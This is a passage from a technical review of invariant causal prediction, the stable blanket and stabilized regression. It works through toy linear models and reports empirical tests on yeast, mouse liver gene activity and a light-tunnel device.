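In the earlier example with a hidden confounder $H$ of $X_1$ and $Y$, a shift of $X_1$ changes both the mean of $Y$ and its mean given $X_1$. Neither the empty set nor $\{X_1\}$ is invariant, so the method returns no causes. More generally, Peters and colleagues show that if no effects cancel exactly, hidden confounders can make the method return indirect causes of $Y$ but not descendants of $Y$. If the environments act directly on $Y$, no set is invariant and the method again returns nothing. These results assume perfect tests. In a small sample, the tests may reject the true set and accept one that is not invariant.

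In simulations of 100 kinds of random linear model, invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while the rates of all competing methods reached 40% or more. However, it was the best method for recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, which infers causal directions from non-normal noise, was best in 54.

### The yeast experiment

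Testing the method on real data requires known causal effects to check against. Peters and colleagues used activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. They treated each gene in turn as the response, with the ordinary samples as one environment and deletion strains as the other.

To keep the check fair, they divided the strains into three groups and predicted the effects of deleting a gene using only the two groups that did not include its strain. They also left out any strain missing the response gene, since that would be an intervention on $Y$. For each response, they used boosting (a regression method that adds predictors gradually) to pick ten candidates, then applied the residual test to sets of up to three. They aimed to keep the probability of making any false claim to at most 1%. To guard against badly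 fitting models, they ignored a response unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1.

A claimed effect counted as correct if deleting the claimed cause moved the response gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast. Random guesses would be right 9.2% of the time. Invariant causal prediction claimed eight effects that could be checked against the data, and six were correct. The rival methods give no significance levels, so their eight highest-ranked effects were used. IDA and GIES, which estimate causal graphs, each had two correct. Ranking pairs of genes by correlation gave one or two correct, depending on the data used. None of the rival methods did clearly better than guessing.

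The result depended somewhat on the settings. Five of eight claims were correct with the lasso instead of boosting, and nine of 21 were correct with the p-value threshold lowered to 0.01. Bühlmann reports a later analysis that ranked effects higher if they were found consistently across random subsamples. Its first five predictions were correct, as were seven of its first nine.

Six out of eight is far above chance, but six is a tiny fraction of the effects there were to find. There are about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and another gene, so a rate of 9.2% implies more than 800,000 effects of the required size. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it cannot show that the named genes are parents. The two failures also don't fit a 1% chance of any error. Peters and colleagues suggest that hidden variables, nonlinear relations, side effects of the deletions and noise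 in the single measurement of each strain may explain them.

### Nonlinear and time-ordered data

To allow for nonlinear relations of any form, Heinze-Deml and colleagues tested whether $Y$ is independent of the environment given $X^S$. No useful test of this hypothesis can control its error rate without further assumptions, so they compared six kinds of test in simulations. All six kept the rate of false claims close to or below 5%. The most reliable approach fitted a smooth regression to the pooled data and compared the centre and spread of the residuals across environments.

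However, power was low. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the true parents) to 1 (an exact match), the average score was about 0.4 for most tests. Responses without parents raised this average, since an empty output is then correct. For a response with three parents, the score was at most about 0.1. Linear tests have more power when the relation is linear, but can mislead when it is not. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a nonlinear model in which the only set that passes a linear test contains a child of $Y$, although the example requires finely tuned functions.

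Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters adapt invariant causal prediction to time-ordered data without known environments. They divide the series at a grid of possible change points and compare many pairs of segments. If a set of predictors is invariant and the noise is normal, the residual vector divided by its length has a distribution that does not depend on the unknown coefficients or noise variance. They can therefore simulate this distribution to obtain a valid threshold for the largest difference among all the pairs. Adding past values of every variable to each regression extends the method to series in which $Y$ depends on its own history.

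Their example uses monthly data from 1999 to 2017 on the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc. Several of the tests pointed to two of nine candidate causes: the share of foreign-currency investments in the Swiss National Bank's assets, and Swiss GDP. They call the result economically plausible. But they had converted GDP to euros at the monthly average exchange rate, so the GDP predictor is partly an effect of the response.

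### Why the output is a poor predictor

It may seem natural to forecast $Y$ by regressing it on $\hat S$, since $\hat S$ probably contains only causes. But some causes may be missing, and the rest need not be invariant without them. To see this, add a second parent to the chain:

$$X_0 := c + \varepsilon_0, \quad X_1 := X_0 + \varepsilon_1, \quad W := d + \varepsilon_W, \quad Y := X_1 + W + \varepsilon_Y.$$

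Suppose four training environments of equal size cover the combinations of $c = \pm 1$ and $d = \pm 1$. The invariant sets are $\{X_0, W\}$, $\{X_1, W\}$ and $\{X_0, X_1, W\}$, so with perfect tests the method outputs their intersection, $\{W\}$. This output is correct, since $W$ is a cause of $Y$. But $\{W\}$ is not itself invariant, because the mean of $Y$ given $W = w$ is $w + c$, which changes with the environment.

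A regression on $W$ alone has an expected squared error of $3 + c^2$, which is 4 in the training environments and 103 in a new one with $c = 10$. Regression on both parents has an error of 1 everywhere, and so does pooled regression on all three predictors, because $Y$ has no children here. Forecasts based on the output of invariant causal prediction would therefore be worse than those from the pooled regression it was supposed to improve on. When $\hat S$ is empty, the forecast is the training average.

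The accepted sets are a better starting point for prediction, but they still need to be combined or narrowed to one. Heinze-Deml and colleagues combined them in the fertility study. They left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility would change between 1973 and 2008 in each of its countries. Their prediction interval for each country was the union of the intervals from all accepted models. At a target coverage of 80%, these intervals covered 88% of the true changes. Intervals from a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with all nine predictors covered 61%, and intervals based on the average change on the other continents covered 68%. At a target of 95%, however, the intervals based on the average change covered exactly 95%, while the union covered 99%.

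## Which invariant set of predictors predicts best?

Invariant causal prediction intersects the accepted sets because its aim is to name causes. A forecaster can instead compare the sets and use the one with the smallest error. The choice matters even in the toy model of Pfister and colleagues once it includes the second child $X_3$, which no intervention touches:

$$X_1 := \varepsilon_1, \quad Y := X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \quad X_2 := Y + I + \varepsilon_2, \quad X_3 := Y + \varepsilon_3.$$

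As before, the noise variances are 1 and $I = c$ within an environment. Every set that contains $X_2$ has a conditional mean that depends on $c$. The other four sets are invariant:

| Invariant set | Best prediction of $Y$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | $0$ | 2 |
| $\{X_1\}$ | $x_1$ | 1 |
| $\{X_3\}$ | $2x_3/3$ | 0.67 |
| $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | $(x_1+x_3)/2$ | 0.5 |

The intersection of these sets is empty, so invariant causal prediction selects no predictors. The parent predicts worse than the child $X_3$, and the two together predict better than either alone.

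Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had already proposed a method that tests every set of predictors for invariance across the training environments and, among the sets that pass, keeps the one with the smallest error on validation data. If all training environments are identical, every set is invariant, so the method uses all the predictors, whereas invariant causal prediction would use none. In their simulations, the method nearly always kept the non-causal predictors when the environments did not differ. When interventions acted on some of the non-causal predictors, it usually dropped those and kept the rest.

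Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, made a similar proposal for cases where the analyst has the predictors from the new environment but not the response. They also explain what the choice of set involves. Let $\hat Y_A^{\text{train}}$ and $\hat Y_A^{\text{new}}$ be the best predictions from a set $A$ in the training and the new environment. The gap between the ideal prediction, which uses all predictors, and the one we can learn from the training data is then

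$$\hat Y_{\text{all}}^{\text{new}} - \hat Y_A^{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(\hat Y_A^{\text{new}} - \hat Y_A^{\text{train}})}_{\text{transfer bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat Y_{\text{all}}^{\text{new}} - \hat Y_A^{\text{new}})}_{\text{incomplete information bias}}.$$

An invariant set has no transfer bias, so the best invariant set is the one that loses the least information. In the toy model, a forecaster who knew $c$ could use all three predictors and reach an error of 1/3. Leaving out $X_2$ raises the error to 1/2, whatever $c$ is. Using $X_2$ as if $c$ were 0 gives an error of $1/3 + c^2/9$, which grows without limit as $|c|$ grows.

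Magliacane and colleagues tested their method on 200 simulated systems of three variables each. The method makes a prediction only when it can infer that a set of predictors is invariant, which was possible in 121 systems. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the interventions. When the new environment resembled the old ones, it had no advantage and seemed to do slightly worse. On 1,000 small data sets from mice with single-gene knockouts, the method made no prediction for 170 and did about as well as ordinary feature selection on the rest.

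### Intervention-stable sets

If we know the causal graph, we can find invariant sets without any data. Pfister and colleagues call a set $S$ "intervention-stable" if it d-separates every intervention variable from $Y$. In their setting, environments differ only through the intervention variables, which never act directly on $Y$. If $S$ blocks every path from these variables to $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given $X^S$ is the same in every environment. Every intervention-stable set is therefore invariant, even in the stricter sense, and the parents of $Y$ are always one such set.

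Combining two intervention-stable sets does not always give a third. Consider the graph

$$I \rightarrow C_1 \leftarrow A \rightarrow C_2 \leftarrow B \rightarrow Y.$$

The path from $I$ to $Y$ contains two colliders, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Conditioning on only one of them leaves the path blocked at the other, but conditioning on both opens it. We therefore cannot find the most informative invariant set by taking the union of all the invariant sets.

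### Building the stable blanket

The stable blanket is the part of the Markov blanket that survives when we bar some of the children of $Y$. To see how it works, add a few variables to the toy model:

$$X_0 \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow Y, \qquad Y \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow I, \qquad X_5 \rightarrow X_2 \rightarrow X_6, \qquad Y \rightarrow X_3 \leftarrow X_4.$$

The Markov blanket of $Y$ among the predictors is $\{X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4, X_5\}$: one parent, two children and the other parents of those children. The stable blanket takes five steps:

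1. Find the children of $Y$ on which an intervention acts directly. Here that is $X_2$.
2. Bar these children and all their descendants, which removes $X_2$ and $X_6$. Pfister and colleagues write $N^{\text{int}}$ for the predictors that remain, here $\{X_0, X_1, X_3, X_4, X_5\}$.
3. Take the parents of $Y$, here $X_1$.
4. Add the children of $Y$ that remain, here $X_3$.
5. Add the other parents of those children, here $X_4$.

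The result is $\{X_1, X_3, X_4\}$. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, write the same recipe as a formula. If $F$ is the set of barred variables, then

$$SB(Y) = PA(Y) \,\cup\, (CH(Y)\setminus F) \,\cup\, \big(PA(CH(Y)\setminus F)\setminus\{Y\}\big),$$

where $PA$ and $CH$ stand for parents and children.

We have to exclude $X_6$ as well as $X_2$ because $X_6$ is a descendant of $X_2$, the collider in $I \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow Y$, so conditioning on it opens that path. We can leave out $X_0$ because it adds nothing once we know $X_1$. $X_5$ is allowed, but it only helped us interpret $X_2$ and contains no information about $Y$ without it.

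$X_4$ is useful for the reason that $X_5$ no longer is. It is independent of $Y$ on its own, so a search for predictors correlated with $Y$ would miss it. It helps when combined with $X_3$. Suppose that $X_3 := Y + X_4 + \varepsilon_3$, with all noise variances equal to 1. Regression on $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 1. Adding $X_3$ reduces it to 0.67, and adding $X_4$ as well reduces it to 0.5, because we can then subtract $X_4$ from $X_3$.

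### Why it is the best invariant set

Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket as the smallest subset of $N^{\text{int}}$ that makes the rest of $N^{\text{int}}$ uninformative about $Y$. Their Theorem 3.5 shows that this set consists of the parents of $Y$, the children of $Y$ in $N^{\text{int}}$, and the parents of those children. (The journal version misprints "in" as "not in".) The theorem also shows that the stable blanket is invariant and that no other invariant set has a smaller average squared error.

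The stable blanket is invariant for much the same reason as the parents are. The earlier argument still covers every path from an intervention variable that reaches $Y$ through a parent or a barred child, since we condition on no barred variable. The remaining paths reach $Y$ through a child in the stable blanket. If that child is not a collider on the path, conditioning on it blocks the path. If it is a collider, the path reaches it through another of its parents, which is also in the stable blanket and blocks the path.

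No intervention-stable set predicts $Y$ better than the stable blanket. Conditioning on a variable outside $N^{\text{int}}$ opens a path of the form $I \rightarrow X_k \leftarrow Y$, which no other variable can block, so every intervention-stable set lies inside $N^{\text{int}}$. Extra information never increases the error of a conditional mean, so none of these sets can have a lower error than $N^{\text{int}}$ itself. The stable blanket contains all the information about $Y$ in $N^{\text{int}}$, so it has the same error.

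This argument treats every invariant set as intervention-stable. To justify that step, the proof assumes "faithfulness", meaning that no effects cancel exactly. Suppose the environments in the model with two predictors always shift $X_1$ by exactly twice as much as $X_2$. Then $\{X_2\}$ is invariant, as the earlier table of invariant sets showed, and its error is 0.67, lower than the error of 1 for the stable blanket $\{X_1\}$. With even one environment that had a different ratio of shifts, $\{X_2\}$ would no longer be invariant.

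Kühne and colleagues strengthen the theorem. They prove that predicting from the stable blanket gives the smallest expected error in every environment, not just on average, among all predictions that do not use barred variables, including the prediction from the parents. The result covers squared error and the usual scores for predicted probabilities.

### From the Markov blanket to the parents

The size of the stable blanket depends on the interventions. If there are none, we bar no predictors, and the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. If interventions act on every variable except $Y$, we bar every child of $Y$, and only the parents remain. Interventions on all the children are enough to produce this second result. In the larger graph, interventions on $X_0$, $X_1$ or $X_4$ would not change the stable blanket, however strong they were.

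The stable blanket therefore depends on both the system and where interventions may occur. If a hospital replaces the device that measures $X_3$ with one that reads higher, $X_3$ and $X_4$ both drop out of the blanket.

### Comparison with the pooled fit

In the toy model with three predictors, the stable blanket is $\{X_1, X_3\}$. Suppose again that there are two training environments of equal size, with $I = +1$ and $I = -1$, so that the training shifts have variance $V = 1$. Pooled regression on all three predictors gives weights of 0.4 to $X_1$, 0.2 to $X_2$ and 0.4 to $X_3$. Its error in a new environment is

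$$0.36 + 0.04\,c^2.$$

| Predictors | $c = 0$ | $c = \pm 1$ (training) | $c = 4$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (the parent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_3$ (the stable blanket) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three, pooled | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 4.36 |

The pooled fit predicts better than the parent alone for all shifts up to 4, but better than the stable blanket only for shifts up to about 1.87. Using only the parents as the invariant alternative therefore overstates the advantage of pooling.

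For other values of $V$, the pooled fit and the stable blanket tie at $|c| = \sqrt{1.5 + 2V}$, slightly below the $\sqrt{2+2V}$ for the earlier model without $X_3$. If new environments vary as much as the training environments, pooling still has the smaller average error. With $V = 1$, the errors are 0.40 for pooling and 0.50 for the stable blanket, a smaller gap than in the model without $X_3$, where they were 0.67 for pooling and 1 for the parent alone.

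### Better predictions from barred variables

The best invariant set does not always give the best stable prediction. Kühne and colleagues construct an example in which $Y$ is a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, and both predictors are its children. $X_2$ depends on $Y$ in a way that changes between environments. $X_1$ is an exact copy of $Y$ when $X_2 = 0$, and a copy that is wrong with probability $p$ when $X_2 = 1$. The stable blanket excludes $X_2$ because interventions act on it, and $X_1$ because it is a descendant of $X_2$. It is therefore empty, and its prediction is always 1/2, with an expected squared error of 0.25. But a forecaster can predict $X_1$ when $X_2 = 0$, and shift that prediction by $p$ towards 1/2 when $X_2 = 1$. The expected squared error is then at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment, or 0.09 if $p = 0.1$.

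The earlier example with a common child $Z$ of $Y$ and $X_2$ has the same structure. Both $Z$ and $X_2$ are excluded, although their difference measures $Y$ without any shift. In both cases, $Y$ has a child that is not directly intervened on but descends from one that is. Kühne and colleagues show that for every graph with such a child, there is a model in which the stable blanket is not worst-case optimal. If the graph has no such child, and the possible interventions include ones strong enough to replace each directly affected child with pure noise, then no prediction of any kind has a smaller worst-case error than the one based on the stable blanket.

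*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reaches a related conclusion for predictors that are not based on ordinary conditional distributions. It gives a graphical condition under which using all the stable variables is optimal, and finds that otherwise a subset of them may be more robust.

### Hidden variables

Hidden variables change which predictors belong in the stable blanket. In *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026), some predictors enter it only because they share an unmeasured cause with $Y$. There may also be no invariant set, as in the earlier example where a hidden confounder affected both $X_1$ and $Y$ while the environment shifted $X_1$. To rule this out, Xiang first assumes that no intervention acts directly on $Y$ or on any variable linked to $Y$ by a chain of hidden common causes, and later weakens this assumption.

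Kühne and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and sensors for infrared and visible light at three positions. They predicted a yes-or-no response, computed from the first infrared sensor, while interventions changed the two sensors at the third position. In the developers' partial graph of the device, the stable blanket consists of the light source's three colour settings. But the data contradicted some independencies this graph implies, perhaps because background light reached all the sensors. With background light added as a hidden variable, the stable blanket also includes the two sensors at the second position. Predictions that used these sensors had a smaller error than predictions from the colour settings alone. Using every available sensor gave the largest error once strong interventions were possible.

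### Stable predictors and causes

A stable predictor need not cause $Y$. $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$, and $X_4$ neither affects $Y$ nor depends on it. Both are useful only because nothing changes how $Y$ and $X_4$ produce $X_3$.

That can change when people learn how a prediction works. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour, both of which correlate with claims. Drivers who want a cheaper policy may add safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose a different colour, which does not. Once drivers choose colours to get a cheaper policy, colour no longer has the same relation to claims. A model that uses only the causes of claims gives drivers no reason to choose a different colour.

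The predictors in the Markov blanket but not in the stable blanket form the "non-stable blanket". In the larger graph, these are $X_2$ and $X_5$. They help predict $Y$ within an environment, but a regression that includes them can change from one environment to the next. Pfister and colleagues suggest using the stable blanket as a rough guide to what lies upstream of the response and the non-stable blanket as a rough guide to what lies downstream.

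They developed the idea for a study of gene activity in mice on a low-fat or a high-fat diet, with the diets as environments. Suppose the response is the activity of one gene, and another gene falls in the non-stable blanket. If diet does not act directly on the response and there are no hidden confounders, this second gene cannot be a direct cause of the response. It is either a child of the response that diet affects, directly or through another child of the response, or another parent of such a child. A biologist looking for processes that respond differently to the two diets would therefore look among the genes in the non-stable blanket.

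The guide is less reliable in the other direction. A gene in the stable blanket may be a direct cause or an effect that diet does not act on, like $X_3$. The non-stable blanket can also contain genes that are not effects of $Y$, such as $X_5$, which could even be an indirect cause if it also affected $X_1$. To separate the causes from the remaining effects, the biologist would need new environments that act on those effects, such as a drug or a gene deletion.

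## How does stabilized regression work, and how well did it do in tests?

We can read the stable blanket off a causal graph, but analysts rarely have one. Pfister and colleagues therefore introduced a method, stabilized regression, that approximates the best invariant prediction from data with environment labels. It fits a pooled regression on each subset $S$ of the $d$ predictors and averages the results:

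$$\hat f_{SR}(X) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} \hat w_S\, \hat f^S(X^S), \qquad \sum_S \hat w_S = 1.$$

Here $\hat f^S$ is the regression of $Y$ on the predictors in $S$, and $\hat w_S$ is its weight. Older methods such as random forests also average many models, and Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that the data support better. Stabilized regression adds the requirement that a model must also look the same in every training environment to get any weight.

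### The algorithm

The procedure has six steps:

1. If there are many predictors, screen out those that seem irrelevant.
2. List all subsets of the remaining predictors, or draw a random sample of subsets.
3. For each subset, fit the regression and compute a stability score and a prediction score.
4. Discard the subsets whose stability score is below a cut-off.
5. Among the rest, find the subset $Q$ that predicts best, and discard those that predict clearly worse than $Q$.
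6. Give every subset that is left the same weight, and all others a weight of zero.

Screening is necessary because the number of subsets doubles with each predictor. Pfister and colleagues put the limit for an exhaustive search at about 15 predictors, which have 32,768 subsets. For larger problems where the aim is a sparse predictive model, they suggest screening with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then searching all subsets of the remaining predictors. For an exploratory search, they recommend keeping the predictors most correlated with $Y$, about half as many as there are rows in the smallest environment, and sampling subsets up to a fixed size. About 1,000 random subsets were often enough in their simulations.

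Screening can also remove useful predictors. A correlation screen would tend to drop a predictor like $X_4$ from the previous section, which helps only in combination with $X_3$. If the screen drops a parent of $Y$, the remaining predictors may contain no useful invariant set.

The stability score is the p-value of a test of whether $S$ is invariant across the training environments. For up to three environments, Pfister and colleagues recommend the Chow test, applied to two environments at a time. For more environments, they use a resampling test that simulates scaled residuals in the same way as the test for time-ordered data, then compares a statistic such as the difference in mean residuals with the simulated values. A set passes if its p-value is at least $\alpha_{\text{stab}}$. In their experience, values of $\alpha_{\text{stab}}$ between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well.

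The prediction score is usually the negative mean squared error on the training data, so higher is better. To decide which sets predict clearly worse than $Q$, the method draws bootstrap samples (random draws of rows, with replacement) and computes the error of $Q$ in each. With the usual setting $\alpha_{\text{pred}} = 0.01$, the cut-off is the 99th percentile of these errors.

The toy model with predictors $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ illustrates the two filters. Suppose two training environments have 250 rows each and shift $X_2$ by $+1$ and $-1$. If the stability test works perfectly, it passes the four invariant sets. $Q$ is then $\{X_1, X_3\}$, with an error of 0.50, and the cut-off is about 0.57, so no other set gets any weight. With only 25 rows per environment, the cut-off rises to about 0.73, and $\{X_3\}$, with an error of 0.67, also passes. Averaging the two regressions raises the expected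 error slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54.

Lowering $\alpha_{\text{pred}}$ raises the permitted error, so more sets enter the average, including some that predict worse. In the example, a mistake at this step does little harm because all the sets are invariant. Mistakes in the stability filter can do much more harm.

### Why averaging can beat picking one set

The simplest alternative is to use $Q$ alone, which is close to what Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proposed. Kühne and colleagues point out that a single error in the invariance test can have a large effect with this approach. An average is less affected by such an error as long as it also includes some stable sets.

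Take the case with 25 rows per environment again, and suppose the test wrongly passes the set of all three predictors but rejects the other unstable sets. The full set has the smallest training error, 0.40, so it becomes $Q$. The cut-off is now about 0.59, and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ passes too. Picking one set means using the full set, whose error in an environment with shift $c$ is $0.36 + 0.04c^2$. Averaging the two regressions halves the coefficient of $X_2$, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the error becomes

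$$0.415 + 0.01\,c^2.$$

At $c = 10$ the average has an error of 1.4, compared with 4.4 for the full set and 0.5 for $\{X_1, X_3\}$. The stable set alone would have done better, but the analyst does not know which of the two sets is stable. At $c = 0$ averaging raises the error only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.42.

Part of this benefit comes from averaging in general. In any environment, the squared error of an average prediction is at most the average of the individual squared errors, so averaging over the accepted sets does no worse, on average, than picking one at random. If the analyst can identify the best set, using it alone may do better.

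### How weak tests let unstable sets in

A set passes the stability filter when the test finds no clear evidence against it, but this doesn't prove that the set is invariant. In invariant causal prediction, wrongly accepting a set cannot add a false cause, but stabilized regression averages over the accepted sets, so a wrongly accepted set adds its unstable predictors to the forecast. The usual significance level limits how often the test rejects an invariant set, although accepting an unstable set is the greater risk for forecasting.

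Raising $\alpha_{\text{stab}}$ makes the filter reject more unstable sets, but it also rejects the best invariant set more often. At $\alpha_{\text{stab}} = 0.1$, a valid test rejects any particular invariant set up to 10% of the time.

The prediction filter can make the problem worse. Unstable sets often include informative children of $Y$, so they tend to have smaller training errors than the stable ones. If one of them passes the stability test, it may become $Q$ and cause the filter to reject every invariant set.

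Suppose the two training environments have 250 rows each, but shifts of only $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. A test at the 1% level of whether the mean residual differs between them misses the instability of the full set about half the time. When the test misses it, the full set becomes $Q$ with a training error of 0.34, and the cut-off is about 0.39. The best invariant set has an error of 0.50, so it is excluded. The average then contains only the regression on all three predictors, which is the same as pooled regression, and its error in an environment with $c = 10$ is 10.9.

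Enough additional rows from the same two environments would solve this problem, because the test would then detect even a small shift. But if $X_2$ had not shifted at all between the training environments, the full set would be invariant across them, and no test could reject it. Kühne and colleagues therefore note that even unlimited data do not guarantee that such methods find the stable blanket.

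### Ranking the predictors

Stabilized regression can also rank predictors by importance, which was its original purpose in biology. Pfister and colleagues define three measures. The simplest adds up the weights of all sets that contain a predictor $j$. For linear models, they mostly use the weighted average size of its coefficient, after putting the predictors on a common scale:

$$v_j = \sum_S \hat w_S\, \big|\hat\beta_S^{\,j}\big|.$$

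The third measure works for any type of regression. It shuffles the values of predictor $j$ among the rows and records how much the prediction error grows.

To separate stable from unstable predictors, they run the method twice. One run uses both filters and should rank the stable blanket highest. The other, which they call SRpred, leaves out the stability filter and should rank the Markov blanket highest. It scores each set by its error in the environment where it predicts best, so that a predictor that is useful in only one environment still counts. The difference between the two rankings,

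$$v_j^{\text{diff}} = v_j^{\text{SRpred}} - v_j^{\text{SR}},$$

should be large for members of the non-stable blanket.

In the toy model with shifts of $\pm1$, a regression on all three predictors has coefficients 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the stable regression has 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The differences are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, so only the one for the unstable predictor $X_2$ is positive. This again depends on the stability test, because if the full set passes, the two runs give nearly the same coefficients, including for $X_2$.

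### Simulations with larger shifts at test time

Pfister and colleagues compared stabilized regression with other linear methods in two simulations. The smaller one used 1,000 data sets, each from a different random causal graph with 11 variables. One variable, chosen at random, was the response, and four of the other ten received shifts. Each data set had five training environments and ten test environments, with 250 rows per environment. The shifts lay between −1 and 1 in training and between −10 and 10 in testing, so the average squared shift was 100 times as large in testing. Both cut-off parameters were 0.01.

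In 542 of the data sets, none of the shifts affected the choice of predictors, and the stable blanket was the same as the Markov blanket. Ordinary least squares is therefore safe there, and all methods had similar errors, except that instrumental-variables regression was slightly worse. In the other 458, the Markov blanket contained unstable predictors, and stabilized regression performed best overall. Its errors were still substantially larger than in the first group, and some were extreme. Pfister and colleagues attribute these extreme errors to data sets in which the method could not separate stable sets of predictors from unstable ones, as in the example with shifts of $\pm0.2$. A different stability cut-off gave similar results.

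Anchor regression, which penalises differences between environments with a strength set by $\gamma$, did not generalise to the large shifts. Pfister and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, leaving out one or more training environments at a time. The held-out environments also had shifts between −1 and 1, so this procedure selects a $\gamma$ suited to small shifts. The failure therefore has more to do with this tuning than with how well the method can perform at a larger $\gamma$.

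Pfister and colleagues implemented instrumental-variables regression as anchor regression with $\gamma$ fixed at 1,000. At such a high value, the fit makes the mean residual almost equal in all training environments. With unlimited data this should have protected against the test shifts, because five environments allow four independent comparisons, just enough for the four shifting variables. But if one variable happened to shift by similar amounts in all five environments, the data would contain little information about how the prediction should respond to it, and the much larger test shifts would magnify any error. Stabilized regression did better than this method, which they take as evidence that averaging can outperform a direct search for the best invariant prediction.

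However, the simulation does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the two methods also differ in how they look for stability. A comparison with a method that tests all subsets and picks the best one would show directly whether averaging helps, but there was none.

The larger simulation had 1,000 predictors and only 100 rows per environment. The random graphs had about one arrow per variable. Shifts acted only on children of the response, and each child had a 90% chance of being shifted. Pfister and colleagues first used the lasso to reduce the predictors to ten, which leaves 1,024 subsets. The two blankets differed in 357 of the 1,000 data sets. In those, stabilized regression again did best, and its lead over instrumental variables was larger than before. The lasso replaced ordinary least squares in this comparison, because ordinary least squares cannot handle more predictors than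 rows, but it did not generalise to the large shifts either.

The predictor rankings also worked as intended. Pfister and colleagues checked them in the data sets where both the stable and the non-stable blanket had at least one member, 386 in the smaller simulation and 248 in the larger one. Stabilized regression was the best method for finding the stable blanket, and the difference ranking was best for finding the non-stable blanket. SRpred was about as good as least squares at finding the Markov blanket.

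These conditions favoured the method. The models were linear with normal noise, had no hidden confounders and never shifted the response directly. All changes between environments were shifts in the mean, and the stability test compared mean residuals across environments. The test shifts were also large enough that using unstable predictors greatly increased prediction error. Neither simulation included new environments that vary only as much as the training environments, the case that favours pooled regression.

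### Gene activity in mouse livers

Pfister and colleagues developed the method for a study of 57 inbred mouse strains, with the low-fat and high-fat diets as the environments. Researchers had measured proteins from 3,939 genes in liver tissue taken from 315 mice at several ages. They had also measured messenger RNA, the intermediate step between a gene and its protein, for 25,391 genes in 291 mice. The aim was to find genes that work together with a known group of genes, and to learn whether their relation to that group changes with diet.

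For each response gene, Pfister and colleagues kept the 50 other genes most correlated with it and sampled 5,000 of the about 18 million possible subsets of up to six genes. To make the results less dependent on chance, they repeated the analysis on random parts of the data and recorded how often it selected each gene. They set the threshold for a significant finding so that the expected number of false selections was at most one.

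They then plotted each gene by how often the method selected it as stable and how often as unstable. A gene that passes only the stable threshold has a similar relation to the response under both diets, although it may not be among the strongest predictors. A gene that passes only the unstable threshold predicts well under at least one diet, but its relation to the response changes. Some genes pass both thresholds, which means the differences between the diets are too small to classify them.

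In one example, the response was the protein of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. The data included 15 other genes from the same pathway (a group of genes that carry out a biological process together). Of the 19 genes that Pfister and colleagues labelled in their plot, ten belonged to this pathway, three belonged to an adjacent one, three had a plausible but less direct connection, and three had no clear connection. Finding ten pathway members among almost 4,000 candidates is good evidence that the method finds related genes. The plausible connections are weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for them in databases and the literature after seeing which genes stood out.

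A more systematic test used seven known pathways, with each gene in a pathway as the response in turn. The test measured how highly each method ranked the other genes in the pathway, going down each ranking until ten genes from outside the pathway had appeared. The other methods were the lasso, ridge regression (which shrinks all coefficients towards zero), instrumental variables and two versions of plain correlation, one on the pooled data and one on each diet separately.

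Stabilized regression did best on messenger RNA from the ribosome pathway, where it outperformed all the other methods. In most other cases it did at least as well as its competitors and often better, though by smaller margins. On the protein data the methods performed more similarly, and plain correlation often did very well. Pfister and colleagues suggest this is because proteins are closer to the biological processes, so simple associations capture most of the relevant relations. They chose the seven pathways partly because at least one of the comparison methods could recover them reasonably well, so the results may not hold for pathways that are harder to detect.

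Instrumental variables regression was a weak baseline in this study. With two environments, the method only requires the mean residual to be the same in both, and Berarducci and colleagues show that this single restriction may not be enough to identify the causal coefficients. The restriction is even less informative with thousands of genes.

The study tested whether the method can recover known pathway members, not whether it predicts well in a new environment. Pfister and colleagues say two diets are too few for a prediction test. Holding one out would leave a single training environment, in which every set of predictors trivially passes the stability filter. The pathway lists also do not record which relations change with diet, so we cannot use them to check whether the method correctly classified genes as stable or unstable. That would require a third diet or an experiment on the genes.

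### Later tests

The R package *StabilizedRegression* (Pfister, 2022) implements stabilized regression, but few researchers have tested the method's out-of-distribution error on real data. By contrast, Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression on patients from hospitals that were not in the training data.

Kühne and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They adapted the method to yes-or-no responses by replacing the squared error with a score for predicted probabilities and using invariance tests suited to such responses, and called the result stabilized classification. They then applied it to the light tunnel described in the previous section, training on three environments. For the test environment, they chose whichever of 49 possible interventions on the two sensors at the third position lowered the average prediction most. They varied how many of the 49 were available,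 starting with those closest to a reference environment.

The only set of predictors that passed both filters consisted of the three colour settings and the two sensors at the second position. This set was the stable blanket in the graph with background light as a hidden variable, although the method was not given that graph. With at least five of the 49 interventions available, stabilized classification tied for the lowest error with a model that was given these predictors in advance.

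The method passed this real test in changed environments. But the test used a single laboratory device and a response that the researchers constructed from a sensor reading, and they knew that the interventions did not act on that response. Only one set of predictors passed, so the experiment provides no evidence on averaging. It is also not fully independent, since Jonas Peters is an author of both this paper and the original one.

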